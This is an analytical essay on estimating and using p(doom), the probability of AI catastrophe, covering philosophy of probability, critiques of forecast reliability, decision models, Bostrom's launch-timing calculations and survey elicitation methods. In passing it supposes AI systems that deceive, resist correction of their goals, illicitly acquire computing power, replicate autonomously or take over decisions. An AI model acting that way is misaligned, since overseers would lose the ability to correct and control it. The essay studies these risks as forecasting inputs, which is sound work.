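A well-informed forecaster still has to decide how much probability to leave for futures that nobody has thought of. Suppose a woman gives 6% to the routes to doom she can describe, 74% to the other futures she can describe, and 20% to everything else. Her p(doom) is

6% + 20% × q

where q is the share of the undescribed futures, weighted by probability, that end in doom. The answer can be anywhere from 6% to 26%. If she ignores the remainder and rescales the other figures, she gets 7.5%, which amounts to assuming that doom is exactly as common among the futures she can't describe as among those she can.

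Marcus finds it hard to construct a realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, but this doesn't reassure him much. He points out that people once couldn't imagine heavier-than-air flight, and that hardly anyone in 1990 foresaw social networks with a billion users. These examples are reasons to leave room for surprises in general, but we can't infer from them how many of the surprises would be fatal.

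Philosophers call the discovery of new possibilities awareness growth. Many think standard probability theory can't handle it, because the theory would need a "catch-all" category for whatever is missing, and they regard such categories as defective. Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the standard theory. It argues that a person who thinks of a new possibility can now tell apart futures she used to lump together. On this view, someone who first hears of a comfortable life under AI rule would be splitting her "other" category. The category's total probability need not change, unless she also learns from the discovery that she had been overlooking a lot.

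If de Canson is right, the remainder can have a probability, but we still need a way to choose that probability. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) note in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people seem to learn which situations are likely to produce surprising new possibilities. A forecaster could check how often older predictions about technology left out what actually happened. She would then probably give the remainder a higher probability for 2100 than for 2030.

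### The subjectivist reply

Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, don't need a correct way to divide the possible futures. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the price at which she would exchange a sure sum for a prize that depends on the event. The statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from a person's preferences among options.

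For example, we could offer a woman a choice between two bets. One pays $1,000 if AI causes a disaster that kills a million people by 2050. The other pays $1,000 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 10 of which are red. If she is indifferent between the bets, her credence in the disaster is 10%. She doesn't have to divide up the remaining futures to make this choice.

Actual bets are less useful for extinction, because the winner could not collect. But someone can still say what odds they would consider fair without placing a bet.

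Subjectivists would say that someone who gives doom a 26% probability when offered two options and 14% when offered five has made a mistake, or that the survey has measured her belief badly. The philosopher Frank Ramsey thought it absurd for a person's choices to depend on how the options are presented. On this view, if the survey is at fault, she still has a definite degree of belief, and the remedy is to measure it better.

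Some people may have no credence to measure, which is a harder problem. De Finetti's definition assumes that a person has exactly one fair price for a bet, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there may be no such price. Someone might refuse to bet or find a range of prices acceptable. The encyclopedia's entry *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes a belief that is precise but hard to identify by introspection from one that is itself indeterminate.

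A small bonus can help tell indifference from indecision. Suppose the woman can't choose between a prize if the disaster happens and a prize if a red ball is drawn, and we raise the second prize to $1,010. If she was indifferent, she should now choose the ball. If she still can't choose, she was undecided rather than indifferent. If this happens with any number of red balls from 2 to 30, her credence is better described as a range from 2% to 30%. In that case she has no single "true" number for a better scale to recover. A survey that demands one makes her pick a point in the range, and the list of options may determine which point she picks.

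The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that an exact credence can be a mistake because it is more precise than the evidence supports. A range still conveys information, since someone whose range is 2–30% disagrees with anyone who says 90%.

Some people seem to have much more settled credences than others. The college graduates whose estimates fell sharply when the answer format changed can hardly have had a definite credence in extinction. The skeptics whose estimates barely changed over eight weeks of discussion probably had at least a fairly narrow range of credences.

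### Could a perfect reasoner find the number?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argues that the problem would remain even for a reasoner with perfect logic and unlimited computing power. The post calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure on the available evidence. It argues that the chance of AI doom is not canonical, unlike the chance of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth, for which data about orbits force everyone towards the same narrow estimate.

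A perfect reasoner needs starting probabilities, and a standard rule is to favour simple theories. Each extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses a theory halves its starting probability. But the program's length depends on the programming language, and the writer compares a person's framework to a programming language.

The post's two examples are Nick Bostrom, who has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied with a parable about an approaching asteroid. A future in which a deceptive AI kills everyone may be simple to express in Yudkowsky's framework and very complicated in Bostrom's. A future in which institutions keep AI under control may be the reverse. (The writer is using the two men as illustrations, without claiming to represent their full views.)

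Suppose there are only two families of theories, one giving doom a 90% chance and the other 1%, and that shorter descriptions get more weight. If the first family's description is ten bits shorter than the second's in one programming language, the first family starts out 1,024 times as probable, and the overall p(doom) is about 90%. If its description is ten bits longer in another language, the overall p(doom) is about 1%. A theorem limits how much a description's length can differ between the languages to the length of the program needed to translate between them. That program could easily be much longer than ten bits, so the limit may not rule out a disagreement this large.

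The choice of programming language raises the same problem as the choice between length, area and volume in the cube factory. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met a similar difficulty when he tried to turn probability into a branch of logic. In his system, how strongly evidence supported a hypothesis depended on the language used to state it.

Normally, evidence corrects a bad starting point. The rule is

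new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio compares how strongly the two theories predicted what happened. The writer claims that the alarming and reassuring theories fit the history of AI so far equally well. The ratio is then close to 1, and the starting odds hardly change.

New events may not bring people's estimates together, because people interpret them differently. If an AI system finds a large number of unknown security flaws, people using one framework see proof that AI's abilities are growing faster than human control over them, while people using the other see a warning that will lead governments to act in time. The two estimates move apart, and over many such events the gap may grow and shrink repeatedly instead of closing.

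The last part of the argument concerns definitions of doom as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A loss is permanent if, after some point, recovery never comes. No finite stretch of history can establish that, since people might recover a year after the record stops. To estimate the probability by simulating many futures, a reasoner needs a program that eventually stops and labels each future "doom" or "not doom". Any such program will mislabel some futures. The writer proves that reducing the errors requires extra information that neither data nor computation can supply, so it has to come from the reasoner's own framework.

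### Does the evidence really favour neither side?

The writer overstates the case in saying that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter. Ten safe centuries would have a 1 in 1,024 chance if advanced AI carried a 50% risk of doom per century, and about a 90% chance if the risk were 1%. A thousand safe years would therefore favour the 1% theory over the 50% theory by more than 900 to 1. A pessimistic theory could avoid this only by putting the danger later still, but actual pessimists expect little danger that late. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 project saw only about a 6% chance of a bad outcome in later centuries if the world reached 2100 safely.

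Recent evidence has also favoured one side on some questions. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave almost four times the probability that superforecasters did to AI reaching gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad. AI has since reached it, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by the same ratio. The result is arguably evidence of how fast AI is improving and very weak evidence about whether people can control it. But forecasters also named findings about control that would change their minds. One skeptic in the 2023 project would multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 260 if testers found that AI could spread and survive on its own.

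The post is more convincing on whether evidence will lead people to agree. The same finding would have greatly reassured Ume, one of the concerned participants, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected even the project's best question to narrow the gap between a typical pair only slightly. Evidence can move everyone's estimates a long way without producing agreement. The writer proposes that both sides name an observable event that must come before doom, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and agree in advance which way it should move their estimates.

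The argument about permanent loss doesn't apply to extinction by a set date. Whether AI has killed everyone by the end of 2100 depends only on what happens until then, so a finite record can settle it. The same is true of the 2023 project's definition of unrecoverable collapse, because a million years is still finite.

The argument applies to Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, but it probably matters little in practice. The proof guarantees some error, but the guaranteed minimum halves with each extra bit in the definition. For a definition of 100 bits, it is no more than roughly 1 in 10³⁰. A minimum that small is negligible for people who can't give their p(doom) to the nearest percentage point. Disagreement over what counts as humanity's potential is a bigger problem for them.

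The claim about simplicity is the hardest to assess. If two reasonable frameworks differ greatly over which futures are simple, a perfect reasoner could start from either. But the writer doesn't measure how much any two real frameworks differ. Most people who argue about AI accept the same physics and much of the same history and economics, which should make their frameworks easier to translate into each other than two languages invented for a proof.

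### Unreliable or meaningless?

A guess at the number of fish in a lake means something even if nobody will ever count them, though it may be a terrible guess. Similarly, "AI will cause human extinction by 2100" is either true or false, so a probability assigned to it is about something definite, whether or not that probability is reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue only that such numbers don't deserve trust. They don't object in principle to giving one-off events a probability, or to companies using these forecasts privately. They are concerned about governments using them, because governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom. They consider three ways to justify a forecast to a skeptic.

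A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records the insurer chooses. People have suggested comparing human extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

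Nobody has seen a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, but theory lets scientists estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using data from nuclear tests. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and forecasters differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%.

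Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record gives us little reason to trust a forecaster's judgment of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet we would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the logarithmic rule, which penalises confident mistakes especially heavily, and around a trillion under the Brier rule.

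They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. That seems plausible. Their complaint about the logarithmic score is that it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% if the event then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. This argument is weaker, because her best strategy is to report the average, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should say about 5%, which is also the answer required by the law of total probability.

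The Cosmos Institute goes further in *Not Even Wrong*. AI researchers can make checkable claims, for instance about how often a safety technique fails, but the institute sees no tested model that turns such findings into a probability of extinction. Its example of a good probability is John Graunt's 1662 calculation that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six, which anyone could check against the parish records. Similarly, epidemiologists could use hospital data to estimate how deadly COVID-19 was and compare the result with actual deaths.

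The essay also draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the question of how to classify a one-off event arises under every interpretation of probability. Extinction by AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or the appearance of a new kind of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, as each row of the cube table does.

These are good reasons to call p(doom) unreliable, but the institute concludes that the number carries no information about the world. That seems to conflict with its own essay, where it rejects the investor Marc Andreessen's estimate of 0% because nobody can rule out something whose conditions have never been tested. If what we know about the world can make 0% a bad answer, some answers are better than others, even if we can't tell which is best.

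### What happens without a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the AI risk researcher Aryeh Englander asked how they can be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse if nobody can estimate it. He also suggested that a policy should work if the risk is high.

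A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to act on some view of it. Suppose a safety measure would cost $100 billion and halve the risk of a disaster costing $100 trillion. If a government rejects the measure purely because of the cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. This doesn't reveal an exact p(doom), and the government may have other reasons, such as doubting that the measure would work. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for deciding what to do when the evidence is poor, but a government that follows it still faces the question of how large the risk might be.

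Alexander makes a more modest case for numbers. On Astral Codex Ten, he points out that "very unlikely" describes both reaching Pluto by 2050, which would take extraordinary luck, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, which would take new laws of physics. He also gives four reasons to value a top forecasting team's numbers: the team is well calibrated, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, the numbers move sensibly with the news, and people who act on them do better than people who guess. Estimates of AI extinction clearly lack the first two qualities. People can still use them to express what they think, which is enough for Alexander's point about language.

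Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that probabilities do much to clarify what people mean. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. They take this as a sign that people turn vague fears into numbers and back again. But if Khan had said only that she thought the risk was low, they might have agreed with her without noticing that they meant something very different.

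## When is the single number enough for a decision?

The government weighing a $100 billion safety measure needed only one probability, the risk of disaster, because the example assumed that the measure would change nothing else. Many decisions about AI also change the chances of prosperity and stagnation. To make those decisions, people need to know how likely each future is and how much it is worth. The usual way to combine the two is expected value, which weights the value of each future by its probability. If the categories S₁ to Sₙ form a partition and A is one of the available choices, then

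V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × V(S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × V(Sₙ)

### Two people at 10%

Suppose Maya and Oscar agree that doom is worth 0, stagnation 50 and bloom 100, and that going ahead with advanced AI carries a 10% risk of doom. They disagree about the other 90%:

| | Doom | Stagnation | Bloom | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10% | 10% | 80% | 85 |
| Oscar | 10% | 80% | 10% | 50 |

If Maya and Oscar both value a safe alternative at 60, Maya should go ahead and Oscar shouldn't. Comparing their p(doom) figures would not help them find out why.

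P(doom) is enough for a decision only if the choice would be the same however the person distributed the remaining probability. If d is the probability of doom and m is the average value of the other futures, the formula makes going ahead worth (1 − d) × m, because doom is worth 0. The lowest possible m is 50, if everything except doom is stagnation, and the highest is 100, if it is all bloom. With d at 10%, going ahead is worth between 45 and 90. Anyone at 10% should go ahead if the alternative is worth less than 45, and should refuse if it is worth more than 90. If the alternative is worth something in between, the answer depends on m, and so on how they distribute the other 90%.

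Whether it does depends on how good the alternative is:

| Value of the safe alternative | Go ahead, whatever the rest looks like | Refuse, whatever the rest looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | p(doom) below 40% | p(doom) above 70% |
| 60 | never | p(doom) above 40% |
| 90 | never | p(doom) above 10% |

Whether the single number is enough also depends on how people value the outcomes. Someone who values stagnation at 50 is indifferent between certain stagnation and a coin toss between doom and bloom, and many people would refuse that toss. Suppose Maya and Oscar value stagnation at 95 instead. Going ahead is then worth 89.5 to Maya and 86 to Oscar, so both would prefer certain stagnation. The rest of the distribution matters much less to people who think extinction is far worse than missing bloom.

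### Does it matter how finely we divide the future?

A value such as 50 for stagnation already depends on some probabilities, since stagnation could be comfortable or bleak. Leonard Savage discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Nobody can consider every detail of every possible future, so people make decisions using what he called small worlds, simplified descriptions that leave most of it out. His example was a man choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his $1,000. How much the man will enjoy either car depends on things he doesn't know yet, even though he seems to be choosing between three certain outcomes. Savage admitted that he couldn't fully explain how to choose a suitable small world.

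The simplification can lead to a wrong decision if the choice affects the omitted details. A company that goes ahead with AI and then hits a technical limit might leave the world in bleak stagnation, while a well-planned treaty might lead to comfortable stagnation. Listing both at 50 in a table would hide that difference.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's formula, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), avoids this by letting the value of each category depend on the choice:

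V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × V(S₁ and A) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × V(Sₙ and A)

The value of a category is the weighted average of the values of its parts, so the total is the same however the outcomes are divided. For example, Oscar could merge stagnation and bloom into "no doom". Its value to him is (0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 100) ÷ 0.9, or about 56, and 90% of that is 50, as before. Maya's "no doom" is worth about 94. Two categories are therefore enough for a decision, provided that people also report what "no doom" is worth to them.

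This guarantee holds only for people with coherent credences. If his w was 0.85, the man in the anchoring example, whose evidence supported 10%, would give doom 16% when he saw two options and 11.5% when he saw five. If "no doom" is worth 70 to him and doom is worth 0, going ahead is worth 59 after he sees two options and 62 after he sees five. With a safe alternative worth 60, he would choose the alternative in the first case and go ahead in the second, even though his evidence was the same.

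### When 1% and 25% lead to the same choice

If an airline finds that a plane has a 1% chance of crashing on its next flight, it will ground the plane, and a better estimate of 25% would not change that decision. One of the skeptics in the 2023 project similarly argued that if a 1% risk of AI catastrophe already justifies action, it hardly matters whether the right figure is 1% or 25%.

A single probability can be enough to decide on a cheap precaution. The $100 billion measure, which would halve the risk of a $100 trillion disaster, is worth its cost at any risk above 0.2%, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 25% should both support it. But the median skeptic in that project put the risk at 0.12%, which is below the threshold. And if the measure cost $5 trillion, the threshold would rise to 10%, and only those at 25% should still support it.

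The remaining futures matter again if the precaution affects them. Suppose the precaution halves the risk but also moves two percentage points of probability from bloom to stagnation, which lowers the expected value by 1 on the original scale. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should oppose it, because removing half a percentage point of doom is worth at most 0.5. Someone who puts the risk at 25% should support it, because removing 12.5 points is worth at least 6.

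### Risk under each policy

A person's p(doom) also depends on what she expects other people to do about AI. Suppose a woman estimates what would follow from three policies:

| Policy | Doom | Stagnation | Bloom | Value if stagnation is worth 50 | Value if stagnation is worth 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20% | 10% | 70% | 75 | 79.5 |
| Delay for safety work | 8% | 30% | 62% | 77 | 90.5 |
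| Permanent ban | 2% | 90% | 8% | 53 | 93.5 |

If she expects the world to build now with 60% probability, delay with 30% and ban with 10%, her p(doom) is about 15%. None of the policies has a 15% risk, so a government couldn't use the figure to choose between them. If she becomes convinced that governments will agree on a delay, her p(doom) falls to 8%, although she has learned nothing about AI. The policy with the lowest risk of doom isn't always the best choice either. The ban has the lowest risk, but it is the worst of the three if stagnation is worth 50 and the best if stagnation is worth 95.

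These figures have to describe what each policy would cause. The conditional forecasts from the 2023 project generally don't, because participants mostly treated events as evidence about the kind of world they would be in. Jeffrey's formula has the same weakness if it uses ordinary conditional probabilities. Many philosophers therefore prefer causal decision theory, which uses the probability that a choice would bring about an outcome.

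Eliezer Yudkowsky's first objection in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* is that the number depends on what people do. He writes that after he spent two decades telling people to stop exchanging made-up dates for AGI at parties, they started exchanging p(doom) instead. He also objects that people with the same number can have very different ideas of how the future will go, as Nora and Felix did. He adds that most people giving these numbers have no training in calibration, that forcing an intuition into a number may distort it, and that in practice p(doom) works like "some sort of weird astrological sign".

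He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Several people who replied found this question no easier to answer. One asked whether he meant a regulator's policy, a treaty's or a company's, and why it had to be a single policy when several partial ones might work together. Another pointed out that every policy leaves some risk, and couldn't tell whether "prevent" meant reducing it to 10%, 1% or zero. Someone answered that this was pedantic, because people who discuss how to fix a door don't give the probability that a new hinge will work. But predicting the future is much harder than fixing doors. Another commenter noted that nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

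A commenter who works on preventing AI takeover thought it would be "crazy" never to give an overall probability of takeover. In practice, though, this commenter mostly uses the probability of a bad outcome given particular facts about misalignment and a particular strategy for reducing the risk. Using conditional probabilities like this seems the best answer to Yudkowsky, because it accepts his first objection and still gives numbers. His question also leaves out the downsides of each policy, so the woman above might answer "a permanent ban" and still prefer a delay.

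Talking about policies can reveal agreement. A commenter recalled a fruitless argument about the value of free speech that ended quickly once he described the rules he wanted for social media and the other person agreed with them. People with very different p(doom) figures may likewise find that they support the same safety tests.

### What would it be worth to remove the risk?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build a person's p(doom) from four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone the dangerous way or, for the last one, that the AI's goals were good at first:

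- p₁: transformative AI arrives, meaning machines that do all economically valuable work better than people;
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer interfere;
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it would resist correction when they later turn out to be wrong.

The last two are separate routes to doom, so

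p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If AI takes over and neither problem occurs, the result is "cornucopia", an age of extremely fast growth that benefits people. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they made up several sets. The outcomes in this table follow from three of them:

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Doom | Cornucopia | Transformative AI without takeover | No transformative AI |
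|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% | 70% | 0% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 65% | 20% | 0% |

The p(doom) figures are similar, but the chance of cornucopia ranges from 6% to 65%. If every AI takeover counts as doom, even a benevolent one, the same numbers give p(doom) figures of 25%, 30% and 80%.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept. The planner compares a world without a takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with a takeover that raises growth to 30% a year but might kill everyone at once. Benefits count for 3% less with each year of delay.

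The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, and people today are already close to it. The planner then accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. At a risk aversion of 1, there is no such limit, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. A p(doom) of 10% is far above the first maximum but well below the second.

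The 0.28% also depends on an assumed level of consumption at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. The published results fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times that level. If people today consumed only 47 times that level, the planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept a risk of about 9%.

If nobody can stop the technology, the planner must decide how much consumption to give up for safety. Even with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, people left with an eighth of their consumption would regain their original level in about seven years, so this is less absurd than it sounds. For much smaller risks, with p₃ and p₄ both at 1%, the planner would still give up at least 10%.

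Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may well be right, but their figures give the value of removing the whole risk. To set a budget, a government would also need to know how much of the risk each additional billion dollars would remove.

### Surgery or asteroid?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on his comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery. The fatal condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, they would have about 1,400, which is what they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. With a risk x that launching it kills everyone immediately, life expectancy rises if

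(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's limits and those of Growiec and Prettner follow from the same rule. Put doom at 0 and success at 100, and the highest acceptable risk is whatever separates the value of the alternative from 100:

| Model | Value of the alternative | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
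| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5 | 99.7 | 0.28% |
| Bostrom, 20 extra years | 67 | 33% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1 | 55 | 45% |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years | 3 | 97% |

People can also delay the launch, and Bostrom uses his later models to calculate for how long. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime, at a rate of about 2.5% a year in the simple model. Suppose safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth every year. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 55%. That is a relative gain of 10%, which by this standard easily outweighs the deaths from other causes. At a risk of 5%, the chance of success rises only from 95% to 95.5%, which is too little to outweigh them. On these figures, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to a little under 20%, which takes about nine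 years starting from 50%.

Someone who knows only today's p(doom) can't choose a launch date for AGI, because the best date also depends on how fast the risk is falling. In Bostrom's models, an early launch is best if safety progress is very fast, because AI soon becomes safe enough. It is also best if progress is very slow, since waiting then does little to reduce the risk. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. When he adds safety tests, the best plan has no fixed date, and the launch depends on the test results.

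All these models count only people who are alive now. Bostrom explains in a preface to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside the analysis that includes future generations, and that choosing the best date overall would require considering factors he doesn't cover. His earlier work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Someone could therefore keep the same p(doom) but switch from favoring a quick launch to favoring a long delay by counting future generations.

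In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to this restriction and argues that the models leave out what living people want. He suspects that if you asked people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would reject even 1%. He cites no survey, but Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom therefore tries a version in which extra years gradually lose value. This mild adjustment would lower the highest acceptable risk in the simple model only from 97% to about 93%. Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

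Yudkowsky answered on X with "Asteroid of Immortality", a parable in which AGI is an approaching asteroid. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, it mocks the hope that AGI will bring eternal life as the reasoning of a cult. The LessWrong writer sees this mainly as a dispute about how to make the decision, since Bostrom's calculations cover risks from 1% to 99%. But the size of the risk still matters when it is very high. At 99%, launching leaves people with an average of 14 years to live, so under Bostrom's simple model nobody should launch, which is also Yudkowsky's view. At 95% the average is 70 years, and launching is the better choice under the model even though it would probably kill everyone, while someone who sees AGI as an asteroid would still want to stop it.

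## How should forecasts be collected and combined?

A calculation like Bostrom's starts from a risk figure, which for AI usually comes from several people's answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire's writer has to provide a list of outcomes, but can measure how much that list affects the answers and correct for part of the effect before combining them.

### Asking in more than one way

The simplest check is to ask about the same event using different lists of outcomes and compare the answers. In one experiment, 308 students at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated how often ten tosses of a fair coin would give each number of heads. The correct probability of exactly five heads is about 25%.

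| Categories offered | Average answer for exactly five heads |
|---|---|
| Each of the 11 possible numbers | 28% |
| Five categories | 32% |
| Fewer than five, five, more than five | 33% |
| Five, any other number | 34% |

The comparison shows the problem but not which list is best. The longest list came closest for five heads, but the five-category list came closer for four heads.

Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, uses these data to work back from the answers to the beliefs behind them. In his model, a person raises her probability for each category to the power w and rescales the results to sum to 100%. At a w of 1 she reports exactly what she believes, and at 0 she gives every category the same probability. For a yes-or-no question, the model can be run backwards:

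b ÷ (1 − b) = (r ÷ (1 − r))^(1/w)

Here r is the reported probability and b is the underlying belief. Suppose a forecaster answers three separate questions and gives doom 18%, bloom 57% and stagnation 36%, which makes 111%. Her underlying beliefs should sum to 100%, and they do when w is about 0.68, which gives doom 10%, bloom 60% and stagnation 30%. Dividing each answer by 1.11 would also bring the total to 100%, but would leave doom at 16%.

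A single w of 0.70 fitted the students' yes-or-no answers well, and the beliefs recovered with it were close to the true probabilities. But on the list with three categories, the students gave each category about a third, which implies a w of almost zero, and on the list with five, they exaggerated the differences. A researcher therefore can't estimate a correction from one list and apply it to another.

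Checking that the parts sum to the whole is also useful, but it can hide the bias. Suleymanov recommends telling people that their answers must sum to 100%, because otherwise they tend to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question. The students' 11 separate answers added up to 165%, while their answers on the three longer lists summed to exactly 100%. But their probability for five heads still depended on the list. It would be better to ask about doom and its parts separately, record how far the parts exceed the whole, and then ask for the full breakdown.

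Prava and colleagues found that the amount of bias could also depend on the order of these questions and on whether they appeared on the same screen. Some bias persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, so they recommend estimating it with a model and correcting for it afterwards. With enough participants, a researcher can instead give each list to a different group.

Another remedy is to let forecasters draw up the categories themselves. The researcher then gives no hint about which futures deserve attention, and forecasters may raise some that she overlooked. But someone who lists four kinds of doom and one kind of survival could still be biased by his own list. Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, tested a stricter version, in which people reveal which events they consider equally likely. Someone who is equally willing to bet on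 AGI arriving before 2040 or after it must give each a probability of 50%. Baillon found that this method avoids people's known bias toward betting on some subjects over others. He discusses one limitation, event splitting, which support theory also describes.

### Subtracting the starting point

Robert Clemen and Canan Ulu proposed a correction based on the linear anchoring model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008). In this model, answers to yes-or-no questions are all pulled toward an equal share of 1/2, so subtracting one answer from another cancels that share's contribution.

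Clemen and Ulu developed the method for quantities such as prices or dates, but it also works for named outcomes under the same model. Suppose the only possible outcomes are doom, stagnation and bloom, and a woman's evidence supports 10% for doom, 30% for stagnation and 60% for bloom. Her w is 0.8, so each answer is 0.8 times what her evidence supports, plus 10 percentage points.

| Question | Evidence supports | She answers |
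|---|---|---|
| Will there be doom? | 10% | 18% |
| Will there be stagnation? | 30% | 34% |
| Will there be doom or stagnation? | 40% | 42% |
| Will there be stagnation or bloom? | 90% | 82% |

The researcher sees only the last column, and finds the rest in four steps:

1. Doom is the difference between "doom or stagnation" and "stagnation": 42 − 34 = 8.
2. Stagnation is the difference between "doom or stagnation" and "doom": 42 − 18 = 24.
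3. Bloom is the difference between "stagnation or bloom" and "stagnation": 82 − 34 = 48.
4. The differences sum to 80. Dividing each by 0.8 gives 10%, 30% and 60%.

Her probabilities are "interior additive", in the sense that adding doom to any event raises her answer by 8 points, except at the ends of the scale. This holds even though her answers for the three separate outcomes (18%, 34% and 58%) sum to 110%. Going from an impossible event to doom raises her answer by 18 points, because nobody gives an impossible event a starting share of 1/2.

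In the method's first test, the corrected probabilities showed little or no partition dependence, but that evidence was preliminary. The method also magnifies small errors. If the woman rounds every answer to the nearest 5%, the calculation gives doom 7% instead of 10%, which is tolerable. But if her evidence supported 0.1%, the difference in the first step would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, and rounding would hide it. The method could therefore correct a p(doom) of 10% or 30%, but not one as low as the typical superforecaster's.

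### Thresholds instead of boxes

Questions about dates, deaths or growth rates don't need categories. A forecaster can name the years by which she sees a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of AGI, instead of dividing 100% among "before 2030", "2030–2040" and so on.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared fixed categories with thresholds by asking 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate in a series of surveys. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.26 with fixed categories and 0.58 with thresholds. Thresholds are therefore better for identifying good forecasters, though this doesn't necessarily mean they produce better forecasts. They also confused some people, who gave thresholds that went down where they should have gone up.

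There is also evidence against asking forecasters to supply thresholds. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments in which people were overconfident when they gave a range for an unknown quantity. The bias almost disappeared when they judged the probability that the same range contained the answer. A researcher could first ask for a range and later ask how likely the true value is to fall inside it.

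A similar question for extinction would be "By what year does the risk reach 1%?", with "never" allowed as an answer. But this wording has its own anchor, since mentioning 1% may suggest that the figure is reasonable. Until someone shows which format produces more accurate forecasts, it seems sensible to give each format to half the participants, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers did.

### Very small probabilities

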